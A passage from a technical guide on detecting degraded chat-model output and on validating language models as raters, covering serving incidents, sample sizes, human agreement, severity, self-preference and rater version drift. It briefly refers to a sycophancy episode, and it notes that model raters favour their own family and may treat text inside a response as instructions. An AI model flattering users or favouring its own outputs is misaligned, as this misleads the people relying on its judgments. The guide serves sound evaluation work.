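If a team had sent 800 separate requests to Sonnet 4 in mid-August, about six would have gone to the wrong servers. But once a request had gone there, follow-ups in the same conversation usually did too, so prompts sent in one long session could have missed the fault completely or hit it repeatedly. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

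The team investigating Codex that autumn found an even rarer fault. A bug in the program that restricts which tokens the model can choose produced sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and some answers switched languages mid-sentence. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. At exactly that rate, it would take 1,197 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Neither the team's own use of Codex nor its main product statistics had shown a general decline. A better feedback tool, which linked each user report to the hardware involved, helped the team trace individual failures.

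### Incidents in 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in March and April 2026 after three separate changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) confirms that the underlying model service was unaffected. The first change, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning. In internal tests, this had made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, but users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

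On March 26, Anthropic changed the program to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic says the change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by its own staff. An unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested versions meant for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week.

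A study of single prompts could not have found this bug, however many it used, because the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Researchers would have had to include resumed sessions as a condition and compare them with uninterrupted ones.

The third change, on April 16, was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop with this line included, and the company withdrew it. This paired comparison found the problem, but only after the release. Anthropic says users' reports allowed it to identify and fix the problems.

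In August 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok gave some users paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026) reports in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* ("Grok keeps sending users nonsense") that TechCrunch journalists couldn't reproduce the fault and that it probably affected a small group. Starting a new session often helped, but not always. Meanwhile, the official status page listed every service as working, as The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) also mentions. A server can be fully operational and still return nonsense, so a team has to monitor the responses as well as the servers.

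OpenAI sometimes lists quality problems on its status page. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into one of its models but did not yet give a cause.

### When to call a condition safe

"No significant difference" is a poor reason to approve a condition, because a small study can easily miss a serious problem. The team should decide before the study how many broken responses it will tolerate. These plans each give a condition that breaks 1% of the time no more than a 5% chance of approval, if raters catch every failure:

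| Broken responses allowed | Prompts needed | Chance of approving a condition that breaks 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The smallest plan takes the least rating work, but it rejects about a quarter of conditions whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. If raters catch only 80% of failures, 800 prompts are enough for the plan that allows two failures.

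A team should not start with the smallest plan and switch to a larger one after finding a failure. If it tests 299 prompts and adds 174 more prompts whenever it finds exactly one failure, the chance of approving a condition that produces broken responses 1% of the time rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

The complete rule for the rounding study could be:

1. **Set the limits.** Use 800 prompts and allow at most two broken responses. Also set the largest acceptable fall in each graded criterion, such as 0.2 points, and separate limits for degraded responses and needless refusals. If a single broken response could injure someone, a limit of 1% is far too high.
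2. **Check the raters.** If the remaining raters catch fewer than 80% of the severely damaged controls, the study can't approve anything. Train or replace them and collect new ratings.
3. **Reject early if necessary.** Stop at the third confirmed broken response. In the invented results, the 4-bit version fails this test and the 8-bit version passes.
4. **Check the graded scores.** The whole 95% confidence interval for each fall must stay within the limit. With 800 paired prompts and a standard deviation of 1, its margin is about 0.07 points either way.
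5. **Resolve objections.** If an expert tester says that something feels wrong, find out what it is and design a test for it before approval. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI committed itself to blocking releases on such evidence even when user tests look good.
6. **Release gradually.** Even with no broken responses in 800 and perfect raters, the true rate could be as high as 0.37%, or 3,700 in every million responses. Give the new version to a small share of users, and keep the old one ready. About 30,000 responses give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. Programs can check that many for empty text, repetition and unexpected alphabets, while user reports linked to the software version and hardware can reveal other faults.
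7. **Limit the approval.** It covers only the languages, session lengths, hardware and combination of settings in the study. If one of them changes, run the paired comparison again.

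## Using language models as raters alongside people

A language model can score responses far more cheaply than people can. In Sunkavalli's study of essay scoring, 110,571 requests to model raters cost about $460, or less than half a cent each. A single human rating for HELM Instruct cost 38 cents on Mechanical Turk. A team could have a model score every response in a large study, but the scores would be useful only if they meant roughly the same thing as people's scores, which can be true for one criterion and not for another.

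### Testing a model rater

1. **Use the same rubric.** Give the model the definitions, level descriptions, rules for "not applicable" and scored examples that people get. Ask about each criterion in a separate request to limit the halo effect.
2. **Have people score a sample.** About 200 responses are enough to start. They should cover every chat model and kind of prompt in the study, and include plenty of poor responses. At least three people should score each one without seeing the model's scores.
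3. **Adjust the prompt on one half and test it on the other.** The best of many prompts usually looks better than it is, because luck helped it win.
4. **Compare the scores on each criterion.** Look at weighted kappa, the average difference and how often each level was used.
5. **Decide criterion by criterion** what the model may rate alone.

In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) had 15 open-weight models grade 631 answers by German students of economics and medicine. They tested whether a model matches the group of human raters about as well as an individual rater does. Models passed on 90 of 103 criteria, most of which were yes/no questions. But the researchers had tried 523 combinations of model and prompt, so the figure might be lower on new answers. They still recommend checking such systems against human ratings.

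For a study of chat responses, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Criterion | Kappa, two people | Kappa, model and one person | Model's average minus people's | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.3 | Model, after correcting for severity |
| Completeness | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.0 | Model |
| Clarity | 0.45 | 0.20 | +0.5 | People |
| Length | 0.25 | 0.24 | +0.1 | Nobody, until the team rewrites the criterion |
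| Factuality | 0.55 | 0.57 | +0.2 | People, checking claim by claim |

The model's factuality ratings match people's here, but people who don't look things up miss many errors, and a model can match them by missing the same ones. A model that searches for evidence, as described under factuality, needs a separate test against known answers.

A model's agreement with the average human score should be compared with an individual person's agreement with the average of other people's scores. If any two people's scores correlate at 0.60, one person's scores will correlate at about 0.70 with the average of three others, because averaging removes some of the others' noise. A model that correlates at 0.70 with the average of three people therefore agrees with them no better than a fourth person would.

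### Good averages and unreliable single scores

In HELM Instruct, Zhang and colleagues compared scores from two 2023 models, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with scores from human raters on Mechanical Turk and at Scale AI. On single responses, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the Mechanical Turk group's and 0.56 with the Scale AI group's. The correlations for Claude v1.3 were 0.50 and 0.48. When the researchers averaged the scores within each set of prompts, GPT-4's correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90.

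Averaging raises a correlation because the two raters' separate errors partly cancel. Suppose the model and the people both detect real differences in quality, with a variance of *a* between the averages and *b* between responses in the same set. Each also makes independent errors with a variance of *e*. Their scores then correlate at

(*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *e*) for single responses, and

(*a* + *b*/*n*) / (*a* + *b*/*n* + *e*/*n*) for averages of *n* responses.

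With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.4, the correlation is 0.60 for single responses and 0.96 for averages of 100, even though the model rater is no better at judging each response.

A correlation of 0.66 leaves a lot of room for error on each one. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1.27, as helpfulness scores did in HelpSteer2, a prediction based on GPT-4's score would typically miss by

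1.27 × √(1 − 0.66²) = 0.95 points.

The error is almost a whole level on a five-point scale, even after correcting for severity. Some of it comes from the human raters, whose scores are noisy too, but a developer still shouldn't discard a response or call it broken because of one score from a language model.

Averaging also does not remove errors that the ratings share. If a model rater scores numbered lists too highly, a chat model that often uses them will get too high an average, however many responses the rater scores.

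HELM Instruct's model raters did worst on understandability and conciseness. They gave most responses 5 out of 5 for understandability, while people gave lower scores more often. Both models gave lower scores for conciseness than people did. Better instructions might have helped, since the models were given only the questions.

A rater that is consistently too harsh is easier to correct than one that gives every response the top score. If a rater scores every response half a point too low, the team can add half a point. But if it gives every response a 5, subtracting half a point makes every score 4.5 and doesn't recover the differences that people noticed.

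### How far just-eval's validation goes

Language models produced all of just-eval's scores. Lin and colleagues checked these scores against human judgments in two ways, neither of which had people give scores from 1 to 5.

People approved 94.1% of a sample of GPT-4's explanations. This suggests the explanations were sensible, but a person can accept an explanation and still disagree with the score. The figure also doesn't cover the safety scores, which came from ChatGPT.

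In the other check, people compared pairs of responses, and their verdicts agreed with the model's 87.8% of the time. The people could choose "same", and mostly did:

| Comparison | Base model with polished examples won | Finished model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 20.0% | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Llama-2-70b | 16.5% | 8.4% | 75.1% |

Lin and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties. If they counted matching ties as agreement, a rater that called every pair a tie would have agreed with people about 73% of the time, and GPT-4 would have closed only a little over half of the gap between that useless rater and a perfect one. If they left ties out, their agreement figure is based on the equivalent of about 54 pairs, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points.

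The human comparisons support GPT-4's ranking of these models, since GPT-4 also gave the base models with polished examples slightly higher averages, by 0.19 points for Mistral-7b and 0.07 for Llama-2-70b. But the comparisons can't show whether GPT-4's scores are too high or too low overall. If GPT-4 had scored every response a full point too high, people would have approved the same explanations and picked the same winners. So people might have given a different helpfulness average from GPT-4's 4.1.

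### Criteria on which people disagree too

A model rater may agree poorly with people on a criterion because people also agree poorly with each other on it. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how chat models' responses change when the user assigns a role, such as cardiologist. For each task, a language model wrote a checklist of yes/no questions on each criterion. The model rater, Qwen3.5-397B, answered the questions, and the share of questions passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5.

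Three people then applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of responses without knowing which response had the role. Over 2,443 checklist questions, the model's kappa with the three people was 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70. Agreement among the people themselves was 0.62. These are the lowest and highest values of the model's kappa with the three people on each criterion:

| Criterion | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
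| Takes the perspective of the assigned role | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Expert depth | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Complete, usable output | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Correct claims about the subject | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| No unsupported specifics, such as invented citations | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Keeps to earlier commitments | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Suitable tone and genre | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Consistent style across turns | 0.06 | 0.51 |

People also agreed poorly with one another on the last two, so the low figures don't prove that the model was a bad rater. Ji and colleagues use those scores only descriptively. A better model rater wouldn't solve the problem, because there is no settled human judgement for it to match.

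However, one style criterion, taking the perspective of a role, had the highest agreement of all. Ji and colleagues suggest that the assigned role gave raters something definite to check against. A team could try the same with tone, for example by replacing "suitable tone" with "a tone suitable for a worried parent with no medical training".

The overall figures measure only how far people and the model agreed on whether a response met each item on a checklist written by a language model. If the checklist left out something important, both would have missed it. A stricter test would have people score the responses from the criterion's definition, without the checklist.

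Agreement among several model raters is weaker evidence than agreement between models and people, because language models can agree closely with each other on a scale whose levels don't work, as Sachdeva and Boudol found using the Rasch model.

### Differences in severity

Kappa and correlation can both hide how harsh a model rater is. Sunkavalli's 2026 audit measured harshness directly and found the 219-point spread, mentioned earlier, between its strictest and most lenient raters. He preregistered the main tests, fixing them before he collected the data. Twelve models each scored three times a set of 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays.

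Two trained people scored each English essay, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale or less. The eleven models' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of the scale, and every model was harsher than the people. Eleven raters will usually spread more widely than two, but in a fairer comparison the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

Asking the same model again doesn't help much, because most of the models gave nearly the same score each time, and that score was generally too low. On three of the four sets of English essays, two trained people's scores were closer to each other than even the best model's scores were to a trained person's.

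The usual remedy is to have people score some of the essays, called anchors, work out how much higher or lower the model scores them on average, and adjust all the model's scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays in an analysis he had not preregistered. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Ten anchors gave most of the improvement, but most of the error remained even with 100.

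The remaining error matters when scores are used to make decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, a severe model, failed essays that people had passed in 56% of all cases. Correcting it with 100 anchors cut this to 10%, but the model then passed essays that people had failed in another 16% of cases, so it still disagreed with the human verdict on over a quarter of the essays.

A single correction also works only if a model is equally harsh on good and bad work. On two sets of English essays, all eleven models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, but the pattern was mostly reversed on another set. A team should therefore compare model and human scores separately for good, middling and poor responses.

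The audit's result on the halo effect is less clear, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The preregistered comparison suggested that models showed at least as strong an effect as trained people, but the models and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. When he had both score the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed a stronger effect than the more susceptible of the two people.

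These sizes may not carry over from student essays to chat responses, but the method does, since any team can have several models score the same 100 responses and compare their averages.

### Calibrating to individual people

A correction for severity treats the human raters as one group. LLM-Rubric, the method of Hashemi and colleagues, instead predicts how each individual rater would score a conversation. It works as follows:

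1. A language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers nine rubric questions about a conversation. For each question, the program records the probability that the model gives to every option, not just the option it picks.
2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities as its input. Some of its numbers are the same for all raters, and others belong to one rater.
3. The network learns from conversations that people have scored. If a rater often gives a 4 where others give a 3, that rater's own numbers come to reflect it.
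4. For a new conversation, the network estimates the probability of each score from a chosen rater. The prediction is the average of the scores, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the network predicts that a strict rater will give a 2 with probability 0.3, a 3 with probability 0.5 and a 4 with probability 0.2. The predicted score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.9. For a lenient rater, the probabilities might be 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives 3.5 for the same conversation.

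Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 ratings by 24 people of artificial conversations about computer help. They then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated from 1 to 4 for overall satisfaction by the person who had taken part in it:

| Method | Typical error | Correlation with the person's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same average score for every conversation | 0.82 | None |
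| LLM-Rubric without individual raters | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.422 | 0.350 |

Typical error here means the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. By this measure, GPT-3.5's own scores were less accurate than giving every conversation the same score. Calibration halved the error, and a large part of the gain came from accounting for individual raters.

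The two columns are hard to reconcile, though. Hashemi and colleagues say that the method explains about three quarters of the variation in people's scores, which would require a correlation of at least 0.86 over the same scores. The discrepancy may arise because they calculated the correlation separately for each rater. If so, the network mostly learned how generous each person is and was much worse at identifying which of that person's conversations went well.

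The scores GPT-3.5 gave for conciseness, redundancy and efficiency had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.06 or less). Together with HELM Instruct's results, this suggests that model ratings on any criterion about length or repetition need particularly careful checking.

Calibration is also limited because, as Hashemi and colleagues point out, the network predicts people's opinions rather than establishing the truth. If it learns from raters who miss confidently worded errors, it will learn to miss them too. The team also has to choose whose opinions to predict. Averaging the predictions for a fixed group of well-trained raters is sensible, and it keeps the standard the same even when some of them are unavailable.

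### Whether a model rater notices broken responses

A model rater can agree well with people on ordinary responses but miss broken ones. If 1% of responses are broken, a sample of 200 contains about two, and the rater could miss both and still agree well with people overall.

The examples from just-eval don't show whether a model rater would detect a response that turns into gibberish after three good paragraphs. GPT-4 correctly gave a low helpfulness score of 1 to both the false answer about Facebook and the needless refusal, but both responses were fluent.

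A base model may continue its answer with an invented question or what looks like a filled-in scoring form, and the model rater could mistake this text for part of its instructions. The prompt should clearly mark where the response begins and ends, and the team should include a few such responses in its test.

The damaged responses described in the previous section can also be used to test model raters. If the model flags 59 out of 59 responses with a given kind of fault, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of such faults. The team also needs a few hundred good responses to measure the model's false alarm rate.

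A model that passes can do the first round of screening. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are broken, and the model flags 95% of them and 2% of the rest. It will flag about 48 broken responses and 199 good ones. Only about a fifth of its flags are right, so its count of broken responses would be about five times too high, but people can find nearly all of the broken ones by reading 247 responses instead of 10,000.

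### Whether it favours its own style

A model rater may give higher scores to responses from its own family of models, which researchers call self-preference. Ji and colleagues had reason to worry about this, because their main rater, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the models they tested. They had Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 200 pairs of its responses with the same checklists. The table gives the effect of assigning a role, in points on the five-point scale:

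| Criterion | Qwen | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, usable output | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 |
| Expert depth | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 |
| No unsupported specifics | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Correct claims about the subject | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Keeps to earlier commitments | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

All four raters agree on the direction of the first three effects, but they disagree on whether a role helps or harms in the last two. Small differences therefore call for caution. Qwen had agreed well with people on whether claims were correct, but that wasn't enough to settle the direction of an effect of 0.08 points.

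The experiment provides less evidence about self-preference, because the same Qwen model wrote both responses in every pair. A general preference for Qwen's style would raise both scores and cancel out when the researchers took the difference. Such a preference would matter much more in a comparison of Qwen with another developer's model.

To test for it, a team needs two chat models, a model rater from each of their families, and people. Invented averages might look like this:

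| Rater | Model J | Model K | J's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
| Model rater from J's family | 4.5 | 4.1 | +0.4 |
| Model rater from K's family | 3.7 | 3.9 | −0.2 |

Each model rater favours its own family by 0.3 points more than people do. Differences in the raters' severity don't affect this result, because each lead is calculated from a single rater's scores. Without human scores, nobody could tell whether J's rater was biased or J was actually better. If the team can't run this test, it should at least use a rater from a family that isn't in the study.

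### When the rater's version changes

A model rater can also change between one batch of scores and the next. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and every change shifted the average score by more than chance would explain:

| Change of rater | Shift out of 1,000 | Equivalent on a scale from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.18 |
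| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.08 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.28 |

A team that rated last month's responses with Sonnet 4.5 and this month's with Sonnet 4.6 could conclude that its chat model had become half a point worse, even though the chat model had not changed. The team also cannot assume that a newer rater will be stricter, because one Sonnet update raised the scores and the next lowered them.

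Rescoring a fixed set of anchors with both versions reveals such shifts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

The formula for paired prompts in the analysis of scores also gives the number of anchors needed. If the differences between two versions' scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 on a five-point scale, detecting a shift of 0.2 points requires (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.6² / 0.2², or 71 anchors. A set of 100 allows for a somewhat larger standard deviation.

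The following schedule suits a team that uses a model rater all year. The numbers are starting points.

| When | What to check |
|---|---|
| Before first use | Compare the model with at least three people on 200 responses, and test it with damaged responses |
| Every week | Rescore 12 fixed responses at temperature 0, and run the full set of anchors if the scores move |
| Every month, and after any change to the rater's version, prompt, rubric or settings | Rescore 100 anchors and compare the averages and the use of levels on each criterion |
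| For every new chat model or kind of prompt | Have people score 50 new responses, and more if the model's scores differ from theirs |
| In every study | Have people score a random 5% of responses and check everything the model flags as broken |
| Every six months | Have people score a new set of anchors and rescore some old ones |

The anchors can reveal a change in the rater, but not a new weakness in judging unfamiliar text. If a new chat model writes in a style that none of the anchors contain, the rater may score the anchors as before and still misjudge the new responses. So people have to score new responses too. Having people rescore some of the old anchors shows whether the human standard has changed.

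When scores on the anchors shift, the team should stop combining old and new scores. It can rescore the old responses with the new version, or use the anchors' human scores to calculate a new correction for each criterion. It should also repeat the tests that use damaged responses, because the new version may miss faults that the old one detected, and correcting the average score won't fix that.

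Using a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, prevents some unexpected changes, but the provider can still withdraw that version. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through his study when the provider restricted it as an old model. A team should therefore score its anchors with the replacement while the old version is still available. If the old version disappears first, its saved anchor scores are the only basis for comparing the two.
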